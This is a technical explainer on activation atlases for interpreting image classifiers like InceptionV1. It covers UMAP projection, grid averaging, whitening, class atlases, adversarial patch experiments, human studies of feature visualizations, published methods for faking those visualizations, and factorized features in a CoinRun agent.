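The layout of the atlas resembles an earlier kind of map. For *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* (2014), Karpathy ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through a convolutional neural network (CNN) and recorded the 4,096 activations each one produced in a late layer. The t-SNE algorithm then arranged the photographs on a plane, placing those with similar activations close together.

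Such a map shows which photographs a network treats as similar, but not why. The network might group photographs of dogs on lawns because of the dogs or because of the lawns. An activation atlas keeps the map but replaces the photographs with feature visualizations, so each picture shows some of what the activations there have in common.

Karpathy made a version of his map that showed where it distorted distances, a useful feature that activation atlases lack. A flat map cannot preserve all the distances between points in 4,096 dimensions, so he coloured the seams between neighbouring photographs, bright red where their activations were far apart and black where they were close.

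### Sampling a million patches

To build an atlas, the authors ran a million randomly chosen images from ImageNet's training set through InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector from one random position in each. They avoided positions near the edges, where the border of the image affects the activations. For mixed4c, a middle layer with 512 neurons, this gives a table with a million rows and 512 columns.

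Taking one position per image prevents a single photograph from contributing dozens of nearly identical patches of sky. It also means that grass, water and fur, which cover large areas of many photographs, supply more vectors than eyes or wheels.

The authors found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, and *Simple Activation Atlas*, the code notebook published with the article, uses that number for mixed4c. However large the sample, an atlas can show only the kinds of activation that occur in it. The authors sampled from the training set because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognise. They also suggested feeding a trained network an unfamiliar collection of images to produce an atlas that summarises the collection.

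### Flattening 512 dimensions to two

The next step assigns every vector a position on a plane. Principal component analysis could supply the two dimensions, but they may capture very little of the variation in the data. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) applied it to 485,900 paragraphs of text, each represented by 768 numbers, and the first two components accounted for less than 7% of the variance. Trying to preserve all the distances between vectors also worked badly, because most distances are about the same in high dimensions.

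Both t-SNE and UMAP, the method the authors used for most of their atlases, give up on large distances and try to keep each vector near its closest neighbours. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe the algorithm in two stages. The first links each vector to its k nearest neighbours. The link from vector i to its neighbour j has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

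where d is the distance between the two and ρ is the distance from vector i to its nearest neighbour. UMAP chooses σ separately for each vector, so that its k weights add up to log₂ k. The atlas notebook sets k to 20, which makes the total about 4.3. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, and the other 19 share the remaining 3.3. If two vectors give their link different weights, a and b, UMAP combines them as a + b − ab, so 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.9.

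In the second stage, UMAP places all the vectors on the plane and then moves them. Linked vectors attract each other in proportion to the weight of the link, and each vector also repels others chosen at random. The forces weaken until the layout settles.

The notebook measures distance by the angle between activation vectors, regardless of their length, so a weak activation for fur and a strong one can end up in the same place on the map.

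The older t-SNE works in much the same way. Its main setting, perplexity, is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP's stronger attractive forces give tighter clusters. "Activation Atlas" describes both methods as reasonable but prefers t-SNE for atlases restricted to a single class, and suggests that it may do better there because the data are sparser.

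### What the map distorts

UMAP adjusts its scale around each vector, so a vector in a crowded region has the same total weight of links as one in an almost empty region. The map therefore evens out differences in density. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) demonstrated a similar effect in t-SNE with two clusters of points, one ten times as spread out as the other, which came out about the same size. In another example, three clusters looked equally far apart at low perplexity, although one pair was five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 2, five hundred random points in 100 dimensions appeared to form distinct clumps. Ian Johnson later inspired the activation atlas, so the atlas team knew about these problems.

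Coenen and Pearce, in *Understanding UMAP*, also warn that the sizes of UMAP's clusters mean nothing, that the distances between them may mean nothing, and that random noise can look like structure. They think UMAP preserves the overall arrangement better than t-SNE, as do McInnes and colleagues, but tests by de Bodt and colleagues give less reason for confidence. On a set of 23,800 mouse brain cells, both methods separated about a dozen families of cells, but neither showed how the families belonged to larger classes. Across four data sets, t-SNE was best at preserving local structure, while principal component analysis and a distance-preserving method were best for global structure.

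Neighbour-based maps can also place a mixture inside one of the groups it combines. De Bodt and colleagues note that in a map of human genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. An atlas could misplace a patch that is half dog and half sofa in the same way. Better software would not remove every such error. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites theoretical evidence that any method for reducing data to a fixed number of dimensions will misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

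In an ordinary scatter plot, these problems can mislead the reader, but the underlying data remain intact. In an atlas they also affect the next step, because the map determines which vectors are averaged together. If UMAP places two unrelated vectors side by side, the error carries over into the atlas's images. De Bodt and colleagues advise against this kind of use, at least for clusters found in a two-dimensional map. They would use such clusters to label the map but not for further analysis.

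### Drawing the grid and taking averages

The code then lays a grid over the map and averages the activation vectors in each cell. The notebook uses a 20 by 20 grid and leaves a cell blank if it contains ten vectors or fewer. With 100,000 vectors, the 400 cells hold an average of 250 each.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, for fur, floppy ears and water, and a cell contains two patches of dog with activations (4, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 0). Their average is (3.5, 3.5, 0). The cosine of the angle between the average and each vector is 0.99, where 1 would mean the same direction, so the average is a fair summary of both patches.

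Now suppose that the cell contains the vectors (4, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 5), the second from a patch of open sea. Their average is (2, 1.5, 2.5), a mixture of fur, ears and water, and its cosine with each vector is only 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. Neither photograph produced this mixture. Another photograph, perhaps of a swimming dog, might produce it, but the cell contains no evidence of that, and a reader could not tell from the feature visualization that anything was wrong.

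The length of the average gives a sign of how well the vectors agree. Both vectors in each pair have a length of 5. The average of the two dogs has a length of 4.95, while the average of the dog and the sea has a length of only 3.54, because the average gets shorter as the directions of the vectors move apart. Dividing the length of a cell's average by the average length of its vectors would therefore give a rough measure of their agreement. The published atlases can show how many vectors a cell contains, by drawing fuller cells larger, but not how well those vectors agree.

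A large picture means that many vectors landed in that square of the map, but those vectors were not necessarily tightly packed in the original 512 dimensions. UMAP does not preserve density well, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* in the documentation for the UMAP software, umap-learn.

The notebook's averages also depend on the lengths of the vectors, which UMAP ignores, so strong activations count for more. If the dog patch in the mixed cell were twice as strong, (8, 6, 0), the average would be (4, 3, 2.5), whose cosine is 0.89 with the dog and 0.45 with the sea. The notebook also moves extreme outliers to the border of the map before drawing the grid, so a cell there can average vectors that UMAP had placed far apart.

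### Emphasizing the angle

Each average then becomes a picture through feature visualization. The usual objective for a direction v is the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector that the image produces at some position. The article multiplies it by a power of the cosine of the angle between them:

$$(h \cdot v)\left(\frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}\right)^{n} = \frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert)^{n}}$$

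With n = 0 this is the ordinary dot product, and larger values of n put more emphasis on the angle.

Maximizing the dot product alone can favor the wrong image. Suppose a layer has a fur neuron and an ear neuron, and the target direction is (0.6, 0.8). An image that produces (10, 0), with strong fur activation and no ear activation, has a dot product of 6, while one that produces (3, 4), which matches the target direction exactly, has a dot product of 5. Multiplying the dot product by the cosine similarity raised to the power n corrects this. The cosines are 0.6 and 1, so the scores become 3.6 and 5 with n = 1, and about 0.78 and 5 with n = 4, the power used in the notebook.

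This matters more for an atlas than for a picture of one neuron, because the content of an average activation is the proportion in which the neurons fire, and an image that drives one of them very hard loses that proportion. The cosine alone is not enough, since (0.03, 0.04) also has a cosine of 1 with the target, although an image that produced it would barely excite the layer. Keeping the dot product in the formula also rewards strong activation.

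The notebook's code differs from the formula, and the difference could matter. It averages the products over the 512 neurons instead of summing them, and it divides by the length of h but not by the length of v, so the result is only proportional to the cosine. The code also replaces any value below 0.1 with 0.1. If the target vector is short enough, the result never exceeds 0.1, and the objective becomes the dot product multiplied by a constant.

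### Whitening the activations

"Activation Atlas" also reports that the pictures improved after whitening the activations, which means rescaling the layer so that its activations spread equally in all directions. Without this step, neurons that fire strongly almost everywhere dominate most of the averages, which may make neighbouring cells look alike.

The notebook arranges its N sampled vectors as the rows of a matrix A and computes

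$$S = \left(\frac{1}{N}A^{\top}A\right)^{-1}$$

It then replaces v with Sv, so the dot product becomes h · Sv. This is equivalent to whitening both vectors and then taking their dot product.

Suppose a layer has a texture neuron that fires strongly on many things and an ear neuron that fires more weakly. The average square of the texture activation is 100, that of the ear activation is 4, and the average of their product is 10. Then

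$$S = \begin{pmatrix}100&10\\10&4\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{1}{300}\begin{pmatrix}4&-10\\-10&100\end{pmatrix}$$

For a cell with an average of (10, 4), Sv is (0, 1), so whitening changes the target from mostly texture to entirely ear. This happens because, in this sample, the best estimate of the texture activation is 10/4 = 2.5 times the ear activation. An ear activation of 4 therefore predicts a texture activation of exactly 10, and the texture adds nothing distinctive.

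A whitened picture emphasizes what sets a cell apart from the layer's usual activity. That seems desirable in a map meant to show variety, but the picture then represents the average activation less directly. Sv can contain negative entries, which no activation vector in these layers does. Inverting the matrix also gives large weights to directions in which the sample barely varies, and those may be mostly noise. The article states that its authors do not fully understand why whitening helps.

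After these adjustments, the notebook optimizes an 80-pixel picture for each cell over 512 steps, with the usual random shifts, scalings and rotations. Unlike the activation grid notebook, it does not let neighbouring pictures share part of their image, so if two neighbours look alike, it is because their averages are similar.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari provide a basic check on the procedure by making an atlas of an untrained network with the same settings, on a 15 by 15 grid. The map had no clusters and the pictures were not interpretable, so the readable pictures in other atlases must depend on what the networks have learned.

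### Labelling the cells

Each cell can also carry the name of the class it most supports. For every sampled vector, the code computes an attribution to each of the 1,000 classes using the 2018 rule of activation times gradient, with the gradient smoothed at max pooling. It then averages each class's attributions over the vectors in the cell and labels the cell with the class that has the highest average.

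The order of these operations matters because the gradient depends on the rest of the photograph. Suppose two patches of water produce the same activation vector. In a photograph of a river, the vector adds 3 to the score for "canoe", but in a photograph of a beach it subtracts 1. The cell's attribution to "canoe" is the average, 1, even though the vector did not have that effect in either photograph. The label therefore describes an average effect across many contexts. In mixed5b, the class scores are a linear function of the activations, so the gradient is constant and a given vector has the same effect in every photograph.

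In early layers the class labels are close to arbitrary. A texture alone is weak evidence for any class, so the average attributions are tiny, and chance partly determines which class ranks highest.

### Why not use clustering?

The grid is a rather crude way to group vectors, and a clustering algorithm is the obvious alternative. The best known, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. It works in all 512 dimensions and doesn't need a map.

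The article acknowledges that clustering has an advantage over the grid, since a k-means centre is by definition close to activations that the network produces, whereas the average of a grid cell may not be. The authors tried k-means, spherical k-means, which compares angles instead of distances, and DBSCAN, which joins vectors in crowded regions and leaves out isolated ones. They found the pictures "subjectively worse and less interpretable" than those from the grid, but they give no measurement and do not explain the difference. Clustering may have represented the activations less well, or it may have represented them accurately and the activations are less tidy than the map suggests.

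The authors also used a grid because each square divides into four smaller squares, so a reader can zoom in on a region of animals and find more detailed pictures of animals in the same arrangement. Running k-means again with more centres gives a new collection with no fixed relation to the old one. The authors considered the choice between the two approaches an open question and thought a more principled clustering method might improve on the grid.

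### Settings that change the result

Cell size affects an atlas the way bar width affects a histogram. Large cells can average away an important feature, such as a few hundred patches of spectacles among several thousand faces. Small cells preserve it, but they produce too many pictures to look through and leave fewer vectors in each average. Some of the article's atlases change the cell size with the zoom level, which avoids choosing a single size.

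The projection's settings also affect the atlas. McInnes and colleagues explain that using a small number of neighbours in UMAP brings out fine detail but loses some of the overall picture, while a large number does the reverse. When they applied UMAP to random points filling a cube of colours, small values produced structure that was not in the data. The minimum distance between points affects an atlas's averages, because packing the points more tightly changes which vectors share a cell, although McInnes and colleagues regard this setting as essentially aesthetic.

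Coenen and Pearce recommend running UMAP several times with different settings to see which features of the map persist. For an atlas, each new map also requires optimizing a new set of pictures. The whole process takes between several minutes and several hours, according to the article.

Each layer also gets its own map, and the maps are not aligned, so dogs may be at the top left in one layer and at the bottom right in the next. For the same reason, a reader can learn little by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks side by side. The authors saw this as one reason why atlases were not yet much use for improving a network.

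### Words without their spelling

The most basic loss in an activation atlas comes from treating each activation vector as a single item. The article describes activations as combinatorial, meaning that a few hundred neurons, mixed in different amounts, can produce any activation vector in the layer. There are far too many possible mixtures to draw, so an atlas shows the ones that occur in the sample. This finds interesting combinations but, as the article acknowledges, completely loses the structure that produced them.

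Suppose a layer represents ten kinds of animal, each on ten kinds of ground. Describing the parts separately takes 20 entries, while an atlas needs 100 cells, one for each combination, and doesn't show that a dog on grass and a sheep on grass share the same grass. A flat map could put the animals in rows and the grounds in columns. But if each animal can also appear from ten angles, there are 1,000 combinations that vary in three independent ways, and two dimensions can't keep all the related ones together. The map may place a side view of a dog on grass near other dogs, other grass or other animals seen from the side, but any placement will lose some of these connections.

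An atlas gives little help in predicting how a layer would respond to combinations of things that nobody has photographed. A reader who knows that the layer represents dogs and snow separately can guess how it would respond to a dog in snow. But if an atlas cell shows a dog on grass, it is not clear which part of the activation to keep for the dog and which to replace for the snow.

The authors mention two displays that preserve some of this structure: the diagram in *Feature Visualization* that adds pairs of neurons together, and an early prototype of a grid of neuron activations. They also "vaguely suspect" that a clever use of matrix factorization might combine the overview with the parts, but say they do not yet know how. One could start by factorizing the vectors from many photographs together. Each activation vector would then be a sum of groups that all the photographs share, so the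 vectors for a dog on grass and a sheep on grass could both include the same group for grass.

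## What the atlases showed about InceptionV1, and how far to trust them

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes regions that a reader can recognize at a glance in the atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through InceptionV1. Animal heads fill the top left, although they look more like collections of mammal eyes, noses and fur than particular species. Below them are the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on different kinds of ground, and then ground without animals. The ground becomes sandy and rocky and blends into beaches and open water. The other side of the map has many variations of printed text, with people above the text and round fruit, sorted mostly by colour, to the left of the people.

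Many of the water cells support sea animal classes, such as "starfish" and "sea lion", even though their pictures show no animals. Water alone seems to count as evidence for the animals that live in it. The layer does not yet separate lakes from oceans, since "hippopotamus" and "lakeside" appear among the "starfish" and "stingray" cells. Very few ImageNet classes are about people, but many of the photographs contain them, and the cells that show people support classes for things people use, wear or do, such as "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". The link between water and sea animals is more convincing than a single odd label would be this early in the network, because it appears across a whole region of cells.

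The people in the atlas all have much the same skin colour. The authors suspect that this reflects the training photographs, which also supplied the activations for the atlas. The atlas therefore can't show whether the network fails to represent other skin colours or whether the sample contained too few of them. An atlas made from a more varied set of photographs would help distinguish between these explanations.

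"Activation Atlas" also traces paths across the map. Along one path the number of pieces of fruit grows, and along another a single person becomes a crowd. In the plant region, a path runs from sharp to blurred foliage. The article speculates that blur could help the network judge size, because a close-up of an insect usually has a blurrier background than a photograph of a monkey. However, the paths were drawn after the fact on the flattened map, and the article cautions that it is not known how they run through the original 512 dimensions.

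### From textures to near-classes

The atlases show more specific things in later layers. In mixed3b they contain textures and simple patterns. In mixed4c they contain things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and by mixed5b most of the pictures are close to one of the network's output classes. For example, the cells that support "cabbage" are nonspecific in mixed3b. In mixed4c they show leaves that could belong to any plant, and in mixed5b the leaves curl into balls.

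The overall layout changes too. Mixed4a has one vague area of mammals. In mixed4b, animals and people have separated, with some fruit and other food between them, and from mixed4c to mixed4e the regions divide into increasingly specific "peninsulas". This evidence is weaker, because UMAP lays out each layer separately and the authors had to match regions between layers by eye. The change in the cabbage pictures doesn't depend on the cells' positions on the map.

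In mixed4c, sand and water appear in separate pictures, and both strongly support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single picture contains both. "Activation Atlas" takes this as a sign that later layers form new concepts by combining old ones.

A less interesting explanation is that each position in mixed5b responds to a larger part of the photograph than a position in mixed4c, so sand and water more often fall within the same patch. If one set of neurons still responded to sand and another to water, both would fire at that position, and the atlas would show their joint activity as one picture. One can't tell this apart from a new concept using the atlas alone, and would have to look at the neurons or factorize the activations.

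### How a fireboat comes together

To study one class, "Activation Atlas" fades each cell of an atlas according to its attribution to that class. Cells that contribute strongly stay visible, and those that contribute little or count against the class disappear.

For "fireboat", the pattern in mixed4d is quite different from the one in mixed5b, with separate clusters for windows, cranes and water. The window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than it supports "fireboat". The surroundings help separate the two classes, with water behind fireboats and buildings behind streetcars.

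This is the article's clearest example of why it helps to see neurons in combination. A list of the neurons that matter for "fireboat" might include a window detector, but it would not show that the same windows, combined with other features, support a different class. However, the authors acknowledge that they cherry-picked the details they compare, and attributions from mixed4d are only approximate. A more direct test would be to paint out the crane in a photograph of a fireboat and check whether the "fireboat" score falls.

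### Atlases of a single class

To make a class activation atlas, the code selects the activation vectors that matter for the class, arranges only those on a new map, and draws them as before. It can select them in two ways. Filtering by rank keeps a vector if it supports that class more than any other. Filtering by magnitude keeps a vector if it adds enough to the class score, even if it adds more to another class.

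Suppose a patch of plain blue water adds 0.3 to the score for "snorkel" and less than that to every other class, while a patch with a fish adds 2 to "stingray" and 1.5 to "snorkel". Filtering by rank keeps only the water, while filtering by magnitude, with a threshold of 1, keeps only the fish. Rank is better for finding weak background evidence, and magnitude is better for finding things that often accompany the class, such as fish near snorkellers.

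Many class atlases look sensible. The one for "red fox" has pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and snowy or wooded backgrounds, according to the blog post that announced the article. The atlas for "ibex" includes rocky hillsides as well as horns, and the one for "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms. The atlas for "great white shark" has water and triangular fins, but also something that looks like a baseball.

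### Locomotives, baseballs and noodles

"Activation Atlas" follows up such oddities by comparing pairs of classes that are easy to confuse. Each activation vector's horizontal position shows how much more it supports one class than the other, and t-SNE places similar vectors near each other vertically. The paper then picks out pictures near the edges that don't seem to belong, pastes a matching object into a photograph, and reports how the class scores change.

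In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", clear tubes and bird-like creatures appeared on the snorkel side. The scuba side had shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". "Activation Atlas" inferred that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. It calls such detectors "multi-use" features, meaning that they respond to very different things that look alike.

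The baseball appeared again when "Activation Atlas" compared "grey whale" with "great white shark". The picture seemed to combine a baseball's red stitching with a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, and in layer mixed5b it contributed to several ball classes, most strongly to "baseball". Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark", and enlarging the baseball changed it to "baseball".

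For "frying pan" and "wok", the difference was in the food. Something like noodles appeared on the wok side, with strong support for "carbonara". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the original score less than the earlier patches had. This fits the display, where the noodles were closer to the centre and so favoured "wok" by a smaller margin. "Activation Atlas" suggests that the training set may simply have had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. If so, the network learned which pan noodles usually appeared in, which is a different kind of mistake from confusing stitches with teeth.

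Part of the case for studying combinations of neurons is that single neurons are often polysemantic, but here a combination also seems to stand for two things. Averaging may have caused this by mixing vectors from baseballs with vectors from shark mouths. The patch experiment suggests that averaging isn't the whole explanation, because a real baseball did push the network towards "shark", but the experiment doesn't identify the neurons responsible. A stronger test would suppress the suspected direction and check whether the baseball still pushed the network towards "shark".

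### A thousand photographs for each case

A single example can succeed by luck, so "Activation Atlas" also reports tests of ten patches in each case, including the original, on 1,000 training photographs of the starting class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size raised the rate to about 1 in 2. The second figure measures what someone with several attempts could achieve, so the first is a fairer estimate of how well a patch works.

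A patch might also succeed merely by covering part of the whale, so "Activation Atlas" compared each patch with a patch of random noise. The network labeled a photograph of a whale with a baseball in the corner as a shark. The photograph contains no shark, so the patch did more than disrupt recognition of the whale or make the network name the baseball.

The experiment shows that people can use an atlas to form a hypothesis about a network and act on it to change the network's output, but not how often this works. *Activation Atlas* says that not every comparison reveals such a patch, that not every picture in the display leads to an effective one, and that the experiment covered only one model. Knowing how many promising pictures the researchers tried before finding these three would be more informative.

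An atlas is a poor tool for simply fooling the network. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) used an optimizer to design its patches, in one version against five ImageNet networks at once, and the atlas article describes such patches as far more effective than its own. Automated searches can also find natural objects that fool a network. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) searched 265,457 natural image patches for ones that produced activations similar to those of a few optimized patches, and reproduced all nine earlier ImageNet attacks of this kind that its authors knew of. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes the earlier attacks, including some found with feature visualization, as simple proofs of concept designed by hand.

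People also cannot always tell from pictures which object to paste. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) reports no evidence that feature visualization could suggest useful features for making a network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, two classes that share most of their features. The atlas's advantage is that it gave people a reason to try a baseball before anyone knew that such patches existed.

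### Can people read the pictures?

Apart from the labels, everything a reader learns from an atlas comes from feature visualizations, so experiments on whether these pictures help people predict activations are also relevant to atlases. The main experiments tested single neurons rather than the averaged activations in an atlas, but much the same optimization produces both kinds of picture.

The 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues found for synthetic pictures was close to a best case, because people saw nine pictures that strongly excited the neuron and nine that had the opposite effect. In a second experiment, people saw only one strongly exciting picture, as in an atlas cell, and accuracy was about 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Neurons that the researchers had picked as easy to interpret did not give significantly better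 results than random ones, so the selection of attractive examples does not seem to be the main problem.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used InceptionV1 to test the claim that synthetic pictures isolate what causes a neuron to fire. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a different part covered by a square in the average colour of the area beneath it, and asked people which version would excite the neuron more. People were right 68% of the time after seeing synthetic pictures and 66% to 67% after seeing photographs or other alternatives. With no reference pictures they were right 60% of the time, perhaps because covering the main object is usually a good guess. The synthetic pictures helped a little, but there was no sign that they had a special advantage over the alternatives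 in helping people understand causes.

InceptionV1 is also a favourable case for interpretation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and photographs helped people understand units better than synthetic pictures did in every network where they compared the two. Researchers had developed the visualization method mainly on InceptionV1, which may have given that network an advantage.

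The same study made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by having people choose between photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, instead of the most extreme photographs in ImageNet. Accuracy with synthetic pictures fell close to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. This is a concern for atlases because they average activations from ordinary patches, most of them far from any neuron's maximum. The atlas objective is designed to match the proportions in which neurons fire, so its pictures may better represent moderate activity, but these experiments give no direct evidence either way.

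Newer methods produce much clearer pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations have a similar distribution to those of real photographs, rather than maximizing activations. ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.9% of the pictures VITAL made of its classes, compared with 21% for the standard method. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), an earlier attempt to improve the pictures for larger networks, reached 29%. In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately.

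This improvement has a drawback, because pictures made to resemble photographs can also include unrelated things that often appear together in photographs. Görgün and colleagues give the example of a bird's beak, which often appears with grass. They reduce the problem by giving more weight to activations relevant to the chosen neuron, which makes the picture depend on an attribution method as well.

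### Pictures that can be faked

Geirhos and colleagues showed that it is possible to build networks in which the picture generated for a neuron bears no relation to how the neuron responds to photographs.

One of their methods adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. A classifier in the circuit distinguishes photographs from images produced by optimization with 99.49% accuracy. The altered unit responds to photographs as the original did, for example to those of feathers, but it responds to optimized images like a unit for something else, such as doughnuts. Feature visualization then produces a doughnut for a unit that responds only to feathers in photographs. Applying this method to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

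The other method works because optimization produces much higher activations than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added computations to ResNet-50 that are inactive at normal activations but dominate at very high ones. This made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Someone examining the network's structure could notice these additions. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) avoids them by retraining the existing weights, with one part of the training objective changing the picture and another preserving the network's internal representations. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) describes retraining a network to change which photographs excite a neuron most while keeping its predictions about the same, so photographs are not a safe alternative.

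Nobody has suggested that InceptionV1 was tampered with, so these attacks mainly concern anyone who wants to audit another company's network. But they do show that a convincing picture is not evidence by itself. An atlas is somewhat better protected than a picture of a single neuron because its cells average activations that real photographs produced, though a cell's picture can still misrepresent that average. Showing some of the original image patches beside each picture would be an easy check, and Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise combining visualizations with examples from the data.

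### Atlases of other networks

Like the baseball patch, Gilboa and Gur-Ari's study of narrow and wide networks offers a way to check an atlas against something other than a reader's impression. Besides ordinary handwritten digits, they trained networks on digits shifted sideways by different amounts. The narrow and wide networks had similar accuracy, 96.0% and 96.8%, but only the wide network's atlas arranged each digit in a ring, where position corresponded to the shift. In networks trained on small colour photographs, the wide network's atlas separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced, while the narrow network's atlas did not. As with the plain digits, pictures of single neurons were less readable in the wide network.

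If wide networks retain this extra information, it should be useful for other tasks. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks to recognize how far a digit had shifted, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer to name the digit. Width made almost no difference to the first task, but wider networks did much better on the second. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained networks to sort photographs into three broad categories and then retrained the last layer on narrower categories. Part of the gain on the digits may have a simpler cause, since the narrowest networks had fewer neurons per layer than the images had pixels and may have lost information as a result. Performance kept improving once layers had more neurons than the images had pixels, though more gradually.

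Researchers have also used the atlas technique to study one feature at a time. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) maps only the activations that excite or inhibit a chosen feature. It then runs each picture back through the network and colours its border by the feature's actual response, to guard against pictures that look right but have the wrong effect. The paper argues that inhibition in one mixed3b feature serves to keep the response to blurry, low-frequency patterns moderate, whereas the usual visualizations suggested that it serves to make the response strongly negative.

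In the most thorough test of atlases on a newer kind of network, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made atlases for UNI, a vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue. A transformer exchanges information between all parts of an image instead of sliding small filters across it. Each activation vector in this study summarized a whole image patch. Four pathologists then named the tissue or cancer in each picture.

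Gustav and colleagues measured agreement between the pathologists with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.58 for nine types of colorectal tissue, compared with 0.75 for real images. It was 0.82 for five cancers with related ones grouped together. For eleven cancers, it was 0.37 for the broad groups and 0.11 for the individual types.

Gustav and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the cancers being hard to tell apart, because pathologists also agreed less about real images of the types that overlapped in the atlas. That is plausible for adenocarcinomas of the colon and rectum, which look very similar. But the fall from 0.75 to 0.58 on the tissue types suggests that the pictures also lost some information. Even high agreement would not show how the network uses a tissue, since four pathologists can recognize the same tissue in a picture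 without knowing that. The study itself describes its atlases as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations.

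## Factorized features in a game-playing agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), also in *Distill*, used one factorization for a whole video game, whereas the neuron groups of 2018 each described a single photograph. The same few objects appear throughout a game, so a feature can keep its meaning from one frame to the next. Researchers can also remove a feature from the network and count how often the agent then loses.

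In the game CoinRun, the player, or agent, starts at the left of a randomly generated level, dodges enemies, buzzsaws and lava, and earns a fixed reward for reaching a coin at the far right. Hilton and colleagues used reinforcement learning (the RL of the title), which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, to train a convolutional network on the game for about two billion time steps.

The network takes a single frame of 64 by 64 pixels as input and has no memory, so the game shows the agent's speed as two grey squares in the top left corner. The network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each of nine actions, and the value function estimates the chance of finishing the level, with a small discount for time. Most of the article's analysis concerns the value function.

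Nearly all the readable features were in the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 neurons. This was partly by design, because the authors had started from an architecture with more convolutional layers and found that using five instead of 12 concentrated the object features in one place.

### One set of features for every frame

Hilton and colleagues sampled a few thousand frames and built one matrix with a row for every position in every frame and a column for every neuron. Factorizing this matrix produces a single set of directions for the whole game.

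The first factorization, of the activations into sixteen directions, gave features for coins and buzzsaws, but also for walls, the ends of platforms and the edges of the screen. Factorizing the attributions to the value function, one of the targets suggested in 2018, picked out more important things when the number of features was small. With four directions, it gave features for buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left, and a mixed feature for the agent or enemies moving right.

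Attributions can be negative, which NMF does not allow. The paper therefore puts the positive parts in one matrix and the sizes of the negative parts in another, then stacks the two. A position with an attribution of 3 for one neuron and −1 for another becomes two rows, (3, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron still has only one column, so a single feature can cover both positive and negative attributions.

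The attributions themselves come from integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The 2018 rule multiplies an activation by the gradient at that activation. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, here a layer with no activity at all. The attribution of neuron j at position p is

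$$A_{pj}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_{pj}}\, d\alpha$$

where A holds the layer's activations and F is the value that the rest of the network computes from them. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten steps.

Integrated gradients corrects two errors of the older rule. The older rule gives a neuron no credit once the score stops rising with its activation. If a score rises by 0.5 for each unit of an ear neuron's activation up to 3 and then stays flat, the average gradient along the path to an activation of 4 is 0.375. Integrated gradients therefore credits the neuron with 4 × 0.375 = 1.5, the amount it added to the score. The older rule also double counts. In the earlier example, where an ear activation and a snout activation multiply to give a score of 6, integrated gradients gives each neuron 3 points instead of 6.

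Integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, but a different path would divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with the same role and the same value.

### Frames from the game instead of optimized pictures

Neuron groups and activation atlases both depend on optimized pictures, but for this agent the pictures were featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. The authors tried larger and smaller random shifts, a penalty on extreme colours, a different objective, and optimizing factorized directions instead of single neurons. They also retrained the network on randomly generated artwork and on noisy frames. None of these changes noticeably helped.

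They attribute this to how little vision CoinRun requires. The network can recognise an object from a small configuration of pixels. This shortcut works on real frames but behaves unpredictably on other images that an optimizer can produce.

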